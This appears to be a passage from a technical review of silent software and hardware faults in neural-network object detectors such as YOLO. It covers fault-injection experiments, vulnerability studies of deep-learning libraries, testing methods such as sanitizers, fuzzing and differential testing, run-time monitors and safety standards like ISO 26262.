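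The team also ran matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's arithmetic, by itself under the beam. One particle usually corrupted several results, often in a rectangular block. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) found similar blocks when they exposed tensor processing units, which are chips designed for neural networks, to neutrons, protons and heavy ions.

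Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues imitated such damage in YOLOv3 by corrupting the results of individual instructions on the graphics processor, with 2,000 injections for each kind of fault. With 32-bit numbers, flipping one bit affected the output in 2.9% of cases. Replacing the whole result with a random value gave a critical error rate of 39.0%, and doing so in a group of 32 threads raised it to 50.1%. Setting the results to zero in all 32 threads affected the output in only 4.0% of cases. Affected outputs and critical errors are slightly different measures, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the rates.

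A random flip hits the highest exponent bit once in 32 times, while a random 32-bit pattern has a 1 there half the time, which is 16 times as often. This roughly predicts the measured difference, which was about 13 times. These injections used pictures in which the beam had already caused critical errors, so rates on ordinary pictures might be lower.

### Smaller number formats

Many detectors store their weights in fewer than 32 bits, and the number format affects how much a fault changes a weight. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) compares physical fault injection on 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and on 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

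Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.05 gives about 3,300 in 16 bits, compared with 1.7 × 10³⁷ in 32 bits, but that is still enough to overwhelm the other weights in a filter. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit that bit in a 16-bit number, because there are half as many bits. In the YOLOv3 injections, a single flip affected the output in 9.3% of cases with 16-bit numbers, compared with 2.9% with 32-bit ones. But the 16-bit version had fewer silent errors overall in the neutron beam, probably because it used less of the chip.

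Integers have no exponent for a bit flip to corrupt. If an 8-bit format covers weights from −0.5 to 0.5, the worst flip changes 0.05 to about −0.45, which is still within that range. In a 4-bit format with the same range, the worst flip gives −0.5. However, integer formats also need a scale factor to convert the stored integers back to weights, and programs often store it as a floating-point number. Corrupting the scale factor would change every weight that uses it.

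### What a programming fault writes instead

A hardware fault usually changes a few bits of the correct number. A programming fault often replaces the number with data from elsewhere in the program, and what that data looks like as a 32-bit floating-point number depends on what it was before:

| What overwrites the weight 0.05 | Value the network reads |
|---|---|
| A class score that the program has set to zero | 0 |
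| The whole number 80, stored as an integer | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| The four letters "yolo" | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |
| A neighbouring weight of 0.03 | 0.03 |

Lowercase letters always produce huge numbers when read this way, so a text-copying fault that reached the weights could act much like a flip in the highest exponent bit. The experiments on invented objects are a reasonable guide to its effects. A check for extreme values could catch the text but would miss the values in the other three rows.

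Setting a few weights to zero would probably change the detections little, judging by the 4.0% result. But zeros can do more damage elsewhere, such as in the variances that go unread when a weights file is truncated.

Programming faults also tend to corrupt many adjacent values. For example, a four-kilobyte overrun in layer 13 of YOLOv2-tiny would replace 1,024 consecutive weights, all within one or two of the layer's 512 filters. The rectangular blocks of corrupted values in the hardware experiments resemble this damage more closely than single bit flips do, but those blocks appear in the results of a calculation, whereas the overrun corrupts its inputs.

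The biggest gap in the evidence concerns corrupted values that look ordinary. In the tests by Ruospo and colleagues, changing the sign or fraction of one weight never caused an unsafe result. This result is weak evidence about a misaligned weights file, which puts ordinary numbers in the wrong places throughout the network. Many small errors in one filter can add up or cancel out.

A particle strike is random and unlikely to repeat, so running the program again on the same picture would normally give the correct boxes. A programming fault can recur whenever the program gets the same input, producing the same wrong answer. This makes the fault easier to reproduce, unless it depends on thread timing or memory layout.

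Hardware experiments can therefore show what a detector does once a particular wrong value is in place, but not how often a programming fault would put it there. The 1.5% to 4.2% range for weight flips is based on the assumption that every bit is equally likely to change, which is a reasonable starting point for radiation but not for a faulty line of code.

Some injection tools are also meant to cover software faults. *TensorFI* (2020) describes one for the TensorFlow library that represents a software fault as a corrupted output from one operation. It assumes that the inputs, the trained weights and the connections between layers are correct, so it excludes damaged images, misread weights files and wrong layer numbers. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) identifies a wider gap between the failures that occur in AI frameworks and those that injection tools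 can reproduce.

### Experiments that change the code

A more direct method is to introduce a small mistake into the code and run the program. Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, did this with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used three versions of the program, built on TensorFlow, Keras and Theano, and changed both the programs and the libraries. Typical changes swapped plus for minus, replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", or added one to a number. They then trained the network with each of 1,832 faulty versions:

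| Library | Finished without an error | Crashed | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 297 (57.5%) | 217 (42.0%) | 3 |
| TensorFlow | 266 (57.7%) | 195 (42.3%) | 0 |
| Keras | 538 (63.0%) | 315 (36.9%) | 1 |

The median accuracy of the versions that finished was close to normal. Some faults were harmless because the original and changed lines gave the same result. Others were harmful, such as one that lowered accuracy by switching off an activation function. A fault in the code that calculates accuracy produced a score of 884,543 without an error message, although the maximum should be 1.

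Whether the program finished depended heavily on the type of mistake. Adding one to a number let it finish in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the library, but changing a comparison let it finish in only 37% to 49%. Some versions crashed when they tried to read past the end of a list. Darknet's C code might keep running after such a read, so its share of silent failures could be higher.

Jia and colleagues ran each faulty version only once, so normal variation between training runs could hide small effects. They also compared overall accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. They point out that studies of reported bugs are biased too, because people rarely notice bugs that leave accuracy almost unchanged.

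In *MutateNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) changed the compiled code of seven trained image classifiers. They made 21 kinds of change and ran the altered networks on four graphics processors, from a server card to a mobile chip. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" throughout a network's code crashed two of the networks on almost every device and made three others give very different labels on different devices. Adding 0.5 to the limit in each comparison made the labels differ for up to 100% of pictures.

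The devices' results probably differed because the changed comparisons let the program read or write one item too far, where each device had different data. But the researchers compared the devices only with one another, not with the original network, so they would have missed any change that gave the same wrong label on all four. They also changed every matching comparison at once, while a programmer would usually get only one wrong.

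Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment that puts programming faults into a detector's code and counts the missed and falsely detected objects. In the closest example, Li, Cai and colleagues put conversion faults into Faster R-CNN, but they mainly measured how many of the faults an AI agent could repair. A direct experiment would also need realistic faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) note good evidence that artificial faults behave like real ones in traditional software, but say this is largely unverified for deep learning.

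## How common these faults are and how they are found

To learn which mistakes programmers actually make, researchers use the records that open-source projects keep of the faults they have repaired.

### Vulnerabilities in deep-learning libraries

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, classified 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects. They started from 443 CVE entries and from merged pull requests (changes that a project has accepted) containing words such as "overflow", "crash" or "out of bounds", then read the changes by hand.

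| Project | Lines of C, C++ and Python | CVE entries | Vulnerabilities counted | Per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2.95 million | 407 | 2,154 | 73 |
| OpenCV | 1.41 million | 35 | 563 | 40 |
| PyTorch | 1.99 million | 1 | 217 | 11 |
| Caffe | 0.07 million | 0 | 70 | 105 |
| Keras | 0.19 million | 0 | 45 | 23 |

The OpenCV figure matters most for detectors, because both Darknet and Ultralytics' software decode images with it.

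The search was likely to find a larger share of TensorFlow's repairs than PyTorch's, so the table does not show that PyTorch is safer. TensorFlow publishes security advisories, and the researchers tuned their search words on them. PyTorch's developers usually add changes through an automated tool that leaves the pull request marked "closed" instead of "merged", which would hide many repairs from this search.

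The causes are similar to those in Darknet. Poor control of memory and other resources accounts for 950 of the vulnerabilities, and wrong calculations, including integer overflow and division by zero, account for 418. The most common single type is failure to check settings such as the filter size (9.65%), followed by failure to check an array's number of dimensions (8.34%), failure to check an array's size (5.90%), and memory leaks (5.48%).

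An Intel plug-in could not run networks with 32-bit numbers, so an OpenCV developer added a check to prevent a crash. According to Lai and colleagues, the check made the program much slower and could produce incorrect results, so the developers had to repair the code again.

### Failures in students' YOLO programs

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Failure Patterns in Machine Learning-based Object Detection Tasks*, studied 101 YOLOv4 programs from a university course. The students had to train a detector in PyTorch and test it. The most common failures were:

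| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| File or folder not found | 26% |
| Wrong type of value passed to a function | 16% |
| Use of a function or field that does not exist | 15.1% |
| Syntax mistake | 13.2% |
| Graphics card out of memory | 12% |

NaN losses made up only 0.6% of failures, and division by zero 0.3%. The researchers found failures by searching the programs' logs for words such as "error", "exception" and "crash", so nearly all the failures in the study stopped the program with a message. The search would have missed a detector that drew its boxes in the wrong place without logging such a word. In one of their examples, a wrongly indented line made a function return only some of its results, which could have gone unnoticed in another program.

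The programs were also beginners' coursework. Developers usually fix syntax mistakes and missing files before releasing a detector, so these shares are weak evidence of which faults remain in it.

### Faults in driving software

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 faults that developers had repaired by mid-2019 in two open-source programs for self-driving vehicles, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Perception, the part that interprets data from cameras, laser scanners and radar, had 83 of the faults (16.6%), including 55 in object detection. Only planning, which chooses the vehicle's path, had more faults than perception, with 135.

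The study has no category for silent failures, but its table of symptoms allows an estimate:

| Symptom | All perception faults | Object detection only |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, hang, or failure to build or start | 43 (52%) | 30 (55%) |
| Wrong driving behaviour or wrong logic | 20 (24%) | 12 (22%) |
| Camera, file, display or documentation problem | 10 (12%) | 7 (13%) |
| Symptom not reported | 10 (12%) | 6 (11%) |

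About a quarter of the perception faults therefore left the program running but behaving wrongly. Some of these faults may have produced a warning, so the share of silent faults could be lower. It would be 36% if all the faults with no reported symptom were silent too.

Across the two programs combined, memory faults caused a crash in 10 of 15 cases, while numerical faults did so in only 1 of 29. Either memory faults seldom have other effects, or people seldom notice those effects.

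*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) later examined 1,331 repairs made to Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023. Of these, 30 fixed memory problems and 29 changed object detection. The study gives no total for perception and includes only repairs confined to one file, so its figures cannot show whether perception's share has changed.

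### Why silent faults are undercounted

Studies of the libraries that detectors run on also find more crashes than wrong results. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) covers 1,000 faults in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Of these, 514 caused a crash and 243 made the library behave incorrectly without crashing, including 115 that produced an incorrect intermediate state. *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch* (2023) reports crashes for 35% of the faults it examined and lists wrong functionality as the other leading symptom.

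These shares describe reports, and people can report only the faults they notice. Suppose a library has 50 faults that cause crashes and 50 that silently give wrong results. If users report 80% of the crash faults and 10% of the silent ones, the project receives 40 reports of crashes and five of wrong results. Silent faults would then make up 11% of the reports but 50% of the faults.

There is some evidence that silent faults are heavily underreported. When Jia and colleagues put small mistakes into TensorFlow, Keras and Theano, about 60% of the faulty versions finished without an error. This is well above the share of silent faults in the reports, although the two figures are not directly comparable because some of the mistakes were harmless.

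Searching reports specifically for silent faults turns up useful examples, but only of faults that somebody noticed. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes an inspection of 1,168 reports about Keras and TensorFlow that found 77 silent faults the researchers could reproduce.

A count also gives each fault the same weight. One fault in OpenCV's JPEG decoder could affect thousands of detectors, while another might be in a function that no detector calls.

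### Static analysis on 410 known vulnerabilities

Static analysis looked useful in the 2020 study of YOLO's C code, where an ordinary commercial tool reported many suspicious operations, but it did much worse in a test on machine-learning libraries. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri harzevili, Shin and colleagues ran five free tools on code from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and mlpack with 410 known vulnerabilities, and the tools found five of them.

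The paper's abstract gives this share as 0.01%, but 5 of 410 is 1.2%. The printed figure is probably the rounded fraction 0.01 with a percent sign added by mistake. The count of five is also uncertain, because the paper gives four elsewhere and an earlier version, *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023), gives six. The later paper's list of detections also contains six different files, which would still be only 1.5%.

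At least one of the detections looks like a coincidence. TensorFlow's developers fixed a stack overflow by increasing each thread's stack memory from two megabytes to eight. The tool Flawfinder flagged the line because it calls StrCat, a text-joining function with the same name as an unsafe Windows function. TensorFlow's StrCat reserves the space it needs, and the warning was unrelated to the size of the stack.

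Shiri Harzevili and colleagues give several reasons why the tools missed these vulnerabilities. Flawfinder and a similar tool, RATS, search the text for the names of risky C functions, but most of the vulnerabilities did not come from such functions. The other three tools analyse the code's structure but do not account for the libraries' own conventions. For example, TensorFlow leaked memory when it decoded certain damaged PNG images, because a TensorFlow macro ended the function when it found an error, before the line that would have freed the memory. To find this leak, a tool has to account for the macro's ability to end the function and identify the TensorFlow function that frees the image.

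Many of the other vulnerabilities start when a Python user passes an array of an unexpected shape to C++ code. That code may assume, for example, that the array has at least three dimensions. To detect that no code checks this, a tool has to follow the array from Python into C++.

### How both results can be true

The YOLO study tested whether a tool could find anything worth examining, while the later test measured what share of known vulnerabilities the tools would find. A tool that correctly reports 20 of a program's 1,000 faults is useful to the program's developers, although it misses 98% of them.

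The code was different too. TensorFlow and PyTorch have large teams that review and test changes, so the faults that are easiest to find may never have reached the list of 410. Darknet began as one researcher's program, and much of it is plain C that calls standard functions, which general-purpose tools can analyze well.

The two studies also measured success differently. Bloomfield and colleagues reported warnings without confirming that each one was a fault. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues counted a warning only if it matched a vulnerability that developers had already repaired, so a correct warning about an unknown fault would have counted as a false alarm.

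Finally, the tools and settings differed. Polyspace was not among the five free tools. The researchers limited three of the five to warnings closely related to security and ran all the tools only on the files that developers later changed, which may have lowered the score. The researchers cite a study of 27 ordinary software projects in which static tools found 20% to 53% of the vulnerabilities. Running Polyspace and the free tools on the same version of Darknet would show how much the choice of tool matters, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

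Given the low score, a clean result may mean that the scan missed a fault. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a scan of driving software that looked for 37 types of weakness and found 12. Integer overflow and unchecked input were the most common, and complex modules related to perception tended to have more vulnerabilities. The paper takes the absence of the other 25 types as a sign that the projects protect against them effectively, but the scan may also have missed them.

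### AddressSanitizer

AddressSanitizer caught the recent faults in Darknet and OpenCV. A programmer turns it on when compiling a program, and the compiler then adds a test before each read or write. The tool keeps a map of which bytes the program may use.

AddressSanitizer also leaves a forbidden zone on each side of every block. If a layer has 80 biases in a 320-byte block and the program writes an 81st, the write lands in the forbidden zone, and the program stops and prints the line that made the write and the place where the block was reserved. After the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer keeps it out of use for a while, so code that still reads biases from the old address also triggers a report.

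AddressSanitizer makes some silent failures obvious. If the rounding difference in Darknet's grouped layers made the program read past the end of a layer's weights, an ordinary build might keep running, but AddressSanitizer would stop the program at the first such read.

The checks typically make a program about twice as slow, so developers use them mainly in testing, where they cover only the code that a test runs. AddressSanitizer also misses some faults in that code. A wrong layer number could make the program skip the forbidden zone and access another valid block, which AddressSanitizer would not report. It also does not check memory on the graphics card, but Nvidia has a separate tool for that. It would not report a weights file that ends early, because the program reads only memory that it owns.

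Related tools cover other faults. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can report the multiplication that overflows when Darknet calculates a layer's size, and ThreadSanitizer looks for data races.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for signs of failure. An image decoder rejects most random inputs at the header, which makes them a poor test. Many fuzzers therefore start with valid files, change a few bytes at a time and keep any file that makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not. A fuzzer for Darknet could change the numbers in a configuration file, for example by raising the number of filters from 32 to 65,536.

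A fuzzer works best with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, because a small memory overrun may not crash an ordinary build. Li and colleagues found 13 faults with GPU-Fuzz, their tool for testing operations on graphics cards. Most were silent memory errors, which a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed. The researchers reported all 13, and developers have acknowledged several. The researchers do not say how many of the faults could change a network's output.

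Fuzzing is much worse at finding faults that don't corrupt memory. If a detector returns three boxes for a generated image when it should return four, the fuzzer can't detect the error because it has no correct output to compare against.

### Comparing two implementations

When the correct output is unknown, engineers can use differential testing, which gives the same input to two programs that should agree. For example, an engineer could run the same YOLOv4 weights on the same photographs in Darknet and OpenCV, then compare the boxes. Louloudakis and Rajan tested the ONNX Optimizer this way.

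A comparison can reveal a fault only if the test inputs make the fault change the output. For example, it would expose the mix-up of width and height in YOLOv7's server code only if the network's input was not square.

Small differences between two programs' outputs are normal, because the programs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. At a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.501 in one program and 0.499 in the other would be missing from the second program's results, although nothing is wrong. Comparing the network's raw outputs before the threshold avoids this false alarm, but the final boxes must also be compared to test the threshold and duplicate removal.

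Two programs can also produce the same wrong answer. If both decode images with the same faulty version of OpenCV, they get the same wrong pixels. Comparing a library's results on a CPU and a GPU can likewise miss faults, because much of the code is common to both.

### Tests written by language models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, measured how serious that limit is. Their tool, TransFuzz, uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for new faults that resemble old ones. It works in four steps:

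1. The model reads an old bug report and extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the fault and a way to recognise the wrong result.
2. TransFuzz finds other functions with a similar purpose.
3. The model writes a test for each of them, including a check for the expected result, and TransFuzz runs it.
4. The model reviews the original report, its own reasoning and the test's output, and decides whether the behaviour is really a fault.

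An old bug report described PyTorch functions that unexpectedly changed a global setting, such as whether the library records the information it needs for training. Later operations could then behave differently without any message. TransFuzz used this report to choose another function that manages a global setting, and wrote a test for it. Comparing results from the processor and the graphics card cannot find faults like this, because the setting changes the same way on both.

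TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown faults, 12 of which received CVE numbers:

| Library | Silent faults | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 31 | 25 |
| TensorFlow and MindSpore | 0 | 23 |

Of the silent faults in PyTorch, 74% had been there for more than three years, and comparing the outputs of the processor and the graphics card would have missed 96% of them. The researchers report only crashes for TensorFlow and MindSpore, so the count of zero silent faults does not mean that these two have none.

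This is strong evidence that AI can find faults that older automatic tests miss in a library many detectors depend on. But the nine categories of "silent" fault that Zhang and colleagues use include slow performance and misleading messages as well as wrong outputs, so some of the 31 faults could not move a box or change its score. The researchers also did not run a detector to see which faults would do so.

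### Which methods reveal a wrong detection

Only checking the output can show directly that a detection is wrong. A tester can compare the boxes with those from a second program or an earlier trusted version, or with labels drawn by people. Static analysis and AddressSanitizer can find some of the causes of wrong detections, even if nobody has noticed a wrong box.

| Fault | Static analysis | AddressSanitizer | Second program with the same weights | Labelled test pictures |
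|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader accepts a weights file that ends early | Can flag the unchecked read | Misses it | Reveals it if the other program checks the length | Reveal it if the test uses that file |
| Out-of-bounds write changes a weight | Sometimes finds it | Usually finds it if a test triggers it | Reveals it if a test triggers it and boxes change | May show lower accuracy if a test triggers it |
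| Program swaps red and blue | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it if the other program is correct | May show lower accuracy |
| Threshold test keeps boxes with NaN scores | Usually misses it | Misses it | Reveals it if a test produces NaN | Usually miss it |
| Training used wrong labels | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reveal it if the test labels are correct |

These entries are inferred from how the methods work, and no study has tested all of them on one detector. The table leaves out fuzzing because what it finds depends on the check used with it. With AddressSanitizer, fuzzing can trigger more memory errors. When the detector's output is compared with a second program's, fuzzing can reveal wrong boxes on unusual inputs that ordinary test photographs would not include, such as a very narrow picture or one containing NaN.

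## Limiting the damage at run time and arguing that a system is safe

Testing never finds every fault, so a detector in service needs safeguards against the ones that remain. Each safeguard covers only some of the steps between reading an image file and outputting bounding boxes.

### Checks when the files load

A checksum is a short number calculated from every byte of a file. If a publisher lists the checksums of a weights file and its configuration file together, the program can recalculate both at start-up and stop if either differs. This catches a broken download, a changed number in an array, and a configuration paired with the wrong weights. Checking the 45 megabytes of YOLOv2-tiny takes well under a second.

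A program can misread the weight file even when the checksum matches. A loader that expects the shorter header would still shift every weight, so the program should also compare the file's length and the shapes of its arrays with what the network needs. These checks don't catch weights trained on wrong labels.

The program must also stop when a check fails. Users have disabled such checks in several loaders, and programmers sometimes write code that ignores failures. Camara, Adams and Givigi (2026), in *From Leaderboard to Deployment*, found that 69 of 178 research projects on 3D object detection contained code that catches any error and continues without reporting it. Their example ignores a failure to load weights, which would leave the network with its initial weights.

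Weights can also change after loading. RADAR, a method that *TERMon* (2026) describes, stores a signature for each group of weights, recalculates it while the detector runs, and sets the group to zero if the signatures do not match. If a programming fault caused the change, it may happen again, so the program should also report the mismatch. Checking all of YOLOv2-tiny's weights on every frame, at 30 frames a second, would mean reading 1.35 gigabytes a second. Checking a thirtieth of them per frame would still cover the whole network every second.

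### A picture with a known answer

The program can also run a stored picture through the detector at start-up and at intervals, then compare the boxes with a set that engineers have checked. The picture should be a compressed file, so the test covers decoding, colour order and resizing as well as the network. At 30 frames a second, one test a minute uses 1/1,800 of the detector's capacity.

This test would catch many silent failures, such as a truncated weights file that produces no boxes. It would miss a fault that affects only other classes, unusual picture sizes or the live camera. If the fault was already there when the engineers stored the answer, the wrong boxes would pass the test.

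A small error may not move any box's score across the confidence threshold, so the test should also compare the network's raw outputs, with a tolerance for rounding. These expectations follow from how detectors work, but nobody seems to have measured how many faults one test picture reveals.

### Checks on each new frame

Simple input checks compare a frame's size and number of channels with what the detector requires, test whether the picture is entirely black or identical to the previous one, and reject frames that are too old. They take almost no computation and detect a frozen camera or a growing queue, but they miss a picture that is half grey.

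Statistical checks are meant to catch subtler problems. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested one on a small YOLOv5 network that finds runways for landing aircraft. The check measures each picture's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejects the picture if any of the four is outside its usual range in the training pictures.

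The detector made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures. The check rejected 20% of the pictures with mistakes and 19% of the pictures that the detector got right, so it did little better than rejecting pictures at random. When the researchers added mild noise, the check caught every mistake, but it also rejected 99.8% of all the pictures. It would probably miss swapped red and blue channels, because the swap leaves saturation unchanged and barely affects the other three measures.

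### Limits on activations

Engineers can record the range of each layer's activations on normal pictures and make the detector replace any value outside that range with the nearest limit. *RangeGuard* describes one such method, Ranger, as a way to suppress the huge values that faults cause. If a layer's activations normally reach at most 12, an activation of 8.5 × 10³⁶ becomes 12. This should prevent many of the false boxes that follow a flip in a high exponent bit. It doesn't correct wrong values within the normal range, and some clipping functions let NaN through. The detector also has to make an extra pass over the activations of every protected layer.

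Ranger can also be redundant. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that it gave six 8-bit networks no extra protection against deliberate changes to their biases. These networks already clip each layer's output to a fixed range, and Ranger's limits were the same in 91% of the layers.

A designer can instead choose an activation function with a limited output. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), flipping the highest exponent bit of a parameter caused an average error rate of 35% with ReLU, but 15% to 18% with two functions that have an upper limit. Changing the function means retraining the network.

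None of these limits checks the arithmetic, and *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that ECC does not either. For a layer that multiplies a grid of weights W by activations X, a program can use the rule

(sum of the rows of W) × X = sum of the rows of (W × X)

and raise an alarm if the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain. Layer 13 of YOLOv2-tiny has 512 rows of weights, one per filter, so the extra row adds about 0.2% to the multiplications. If the program sums the weights once, at loading, the rule also reveals most later changes to them. If it sums them afresh each time, both sides use the same wrong weight and agree.

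### Monitoring a few layers

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a monitor that raises an alarm and leaves the activations as they are. They had noticed that a memory fault usually makes a few activations enormous, whereas noise or blur in the picture shifts many activations slightly. Their monitor works in four steps:

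1. It adds up the activations in each channel of a convolutional layer.
2. It puts the sums in order and records the smallest, the largest and nine evenly spaced values between them (every tenth percentile).
3. It compares these 11 numbers with their lowest and highest values on a fifth of the training pictures, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the number leaves that range.
4. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the scores, decides whether there is a harmful fault and of which type.

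YOLOv3 has 75 convolutional layers, and 11 numbers from each makes 825. The researchers removed the least useful numbers and found that the detectors needed only two or three, taken from two or three layers. One of these layers usually had to be near the end of the network, because the monitor would otherwise miss memory faults in the last layers. Another in the first half helped it recognise bad pictures.

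They tested three detectors and two classifiers with noise, blur, low contrast and single bit flips in weights and activations. A fault counted as harmful to a detector if it increased the number of missed or invented objects. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful faults that raised an alarm:

| Detector and pictures | Precision, all layers | Recall, all layers | Precision, two or three layers | Recall, two or three layers |
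|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 96.1% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 97.4% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| SSD, COCO | 96.6% | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| SSD, KITTI | 96.2% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 96.9% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, KITTI | 97.5% | 98.7% | 95.9% | 98.9% |

The results for the classifiers, ResNet50 and AlexNet, were similar. The smaller monitor added 0.3% to 1.6% to the detectors' running time, but 10.7% to ResNet50's and 53.8% to AlexNet's, because the classifiers need less computation per picture. The figures leave out runs that produced NaN or infinity.

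Precision would be much lower in service, where faults are rare, than in the tests, where faulty pictures outnumbered sound ones by about two to one. Geissler and colleagues also report that, for each type of fault, between 99.6% and 99.8% of pictures without that fault raised no alarm for it. At 30 frames a second, even a false alarm rate of 0.2% means a false alarm about every 17 seconds. The team also made extra bit flips in the three highest exponent bits, so the results are most informative about faults that create huge values.

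Programming faults limit the monitor in two further ways. If a detector already has displaced weights when engineers record its normal range, that range will include their effects and the monitor will not flag them. The monitor also cannot detect mistakes in thresholding, duplicate removal or coordinate conversion, because these steps come after the last layer.

Two newer monitors are designed to detect less obvious errors. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small second network to predict from a classifier's raw class scores whether a corrupted parameter had changed its answer. They flipped bits in parameters stored in a 16-bit format without an exponent, so every corrupted parameter stayed between −32 and 32. The second network was correct in 90% to 96% of cases and had at most 1.13% as many parameters as the classifier. It raised false alarms in 2.6% to 12%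 of the cases without a wrong answer. It would need changes to work on a detector, which produces a set of scores for every candidate box.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tries to identify when a laser-scanner detector with no injected fault has missed an object. Its monitor tracks five statistics of each channel's activations, including the mean and maximum, over several frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one, which meant more than four false alarms for every correct one in the test set. Activations look much the same whether or not the detector has missed something, and a software fault that leaves them looking ordinary would probably be as hard to spot.

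### Checks on the boxes

A program can check that each box has finite coordinates, a positive width and height, a score between 0 and 1, and a position inside the picture. As with the confidence threshold, programmers must write each check so that NaN fails it. A limit on the number of boxes catches a sudden large increase in boxes.

Comparing frames catches more faults. Dario and colleagues mention monitors that look for objects that vanish briefly or change class from one frame to the next. These monitors can expose a mixed or damaged frame, but they can miss a wrong weight in memory, which can put the same false object in the same place in every frame. They would also miss a detector that never reports anything, because its output doesn't change between frames.

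If a car waits to confirm an object in three frames in a row before acting on it, it reacts two frames later, or 67 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels 0.9 metres in that time.

### A watchdog

A watchdog is a separate program or circuit that checks for a regular signal from the detector. If the signal stops, the watchdog restarts the detector or puts the system into a safe state. It catches crashes and hangs, and adds little overhead.

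The detector should signal the watchdog only after finishing a frame, and include the frame's number. If a separate thread sends the signal, the signal may continue while detection hangs. The frame number also lets the watchdog detect a program that keeps reporting old boxes, which might happen if the graphics card runs out of memory. The watchdog cannot check whether the boxes are correct. Restarting the detector may not help if the same input crashes it again.

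### A second detector and what it shares with the first

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs with two detectors, YOLOv2 in MATLAB and Faster R-CNN in Python. Different people built the detectors and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators, and the design also requires different hardware for each. A monitor passes on the first detector's result only if the second reports the same class and a sufficiently similar box.

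Running two detectors and comparing their results can catch errors that the other safeguards miss, including plausible wrong weights in one detector. It needs roughly twice the computing power and development work, and it loses correct results whenever the detectors disagree. One study set the minimum overlap between boxes at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. At that setting, two boxes of equal size could be offset by half their width and still count as agreeing.

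The design leaves out the camera and the software that prepares its pictures, which the researchers expect ordinary certification methods to cover. Both detectors depend on that software's output. According to *R-TOD* (2020), most detectors, including Darknet, capture camera pictures through OpenCV. If OpenCV crashes, two such detectors stop together, and if it delivers a half-grey picture, neither can find a pedestrian in the missing half. A faulty PyTorch operation could likewise affect two different networks that run on PyTorch.

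Suppose each of two detectors misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the pedestrian in one frame out of a million. But if a decoder they share ruins one frame in 10,000, both fail at least 100 times as often as that. Adelard therefore advises engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experiments where possible to estimate how closely the failures are linked.

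Using a different sensor avoids more of the shared parts. A laser scanner can detect an obstacle without a camera or an image decoder, although it may not identify what the obstacle is. The scanner also adds hardware and can make its own errors.

### What the standards require

Safeguards support a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. For road vehicles, the main standard on faults is ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that Part 6 of the standard sets out a development process in which each level of design has a matching level of testing. At the lowest level, the design must specify how each unit handles errors in its input and output. Darknet's original weights loader would not meet this requirement because it does not check its reads for errors.

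According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO 26262 also requires developers to assess and justify existing software that they reuse. One possible justification is that the software is proven in use. This argument would be weak for Darknet, however popular it is, because nobody has systematically recorded its hours of operation and its failures, and users rarely notice silent failures.

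A detector can also cause an accident without any programming fault, for example by missing a pedestrian in fog. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such limitations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI and gives guidance on arguing that an AI component is safe. That argument has to cover how the network was trained as well as the code that runs it.

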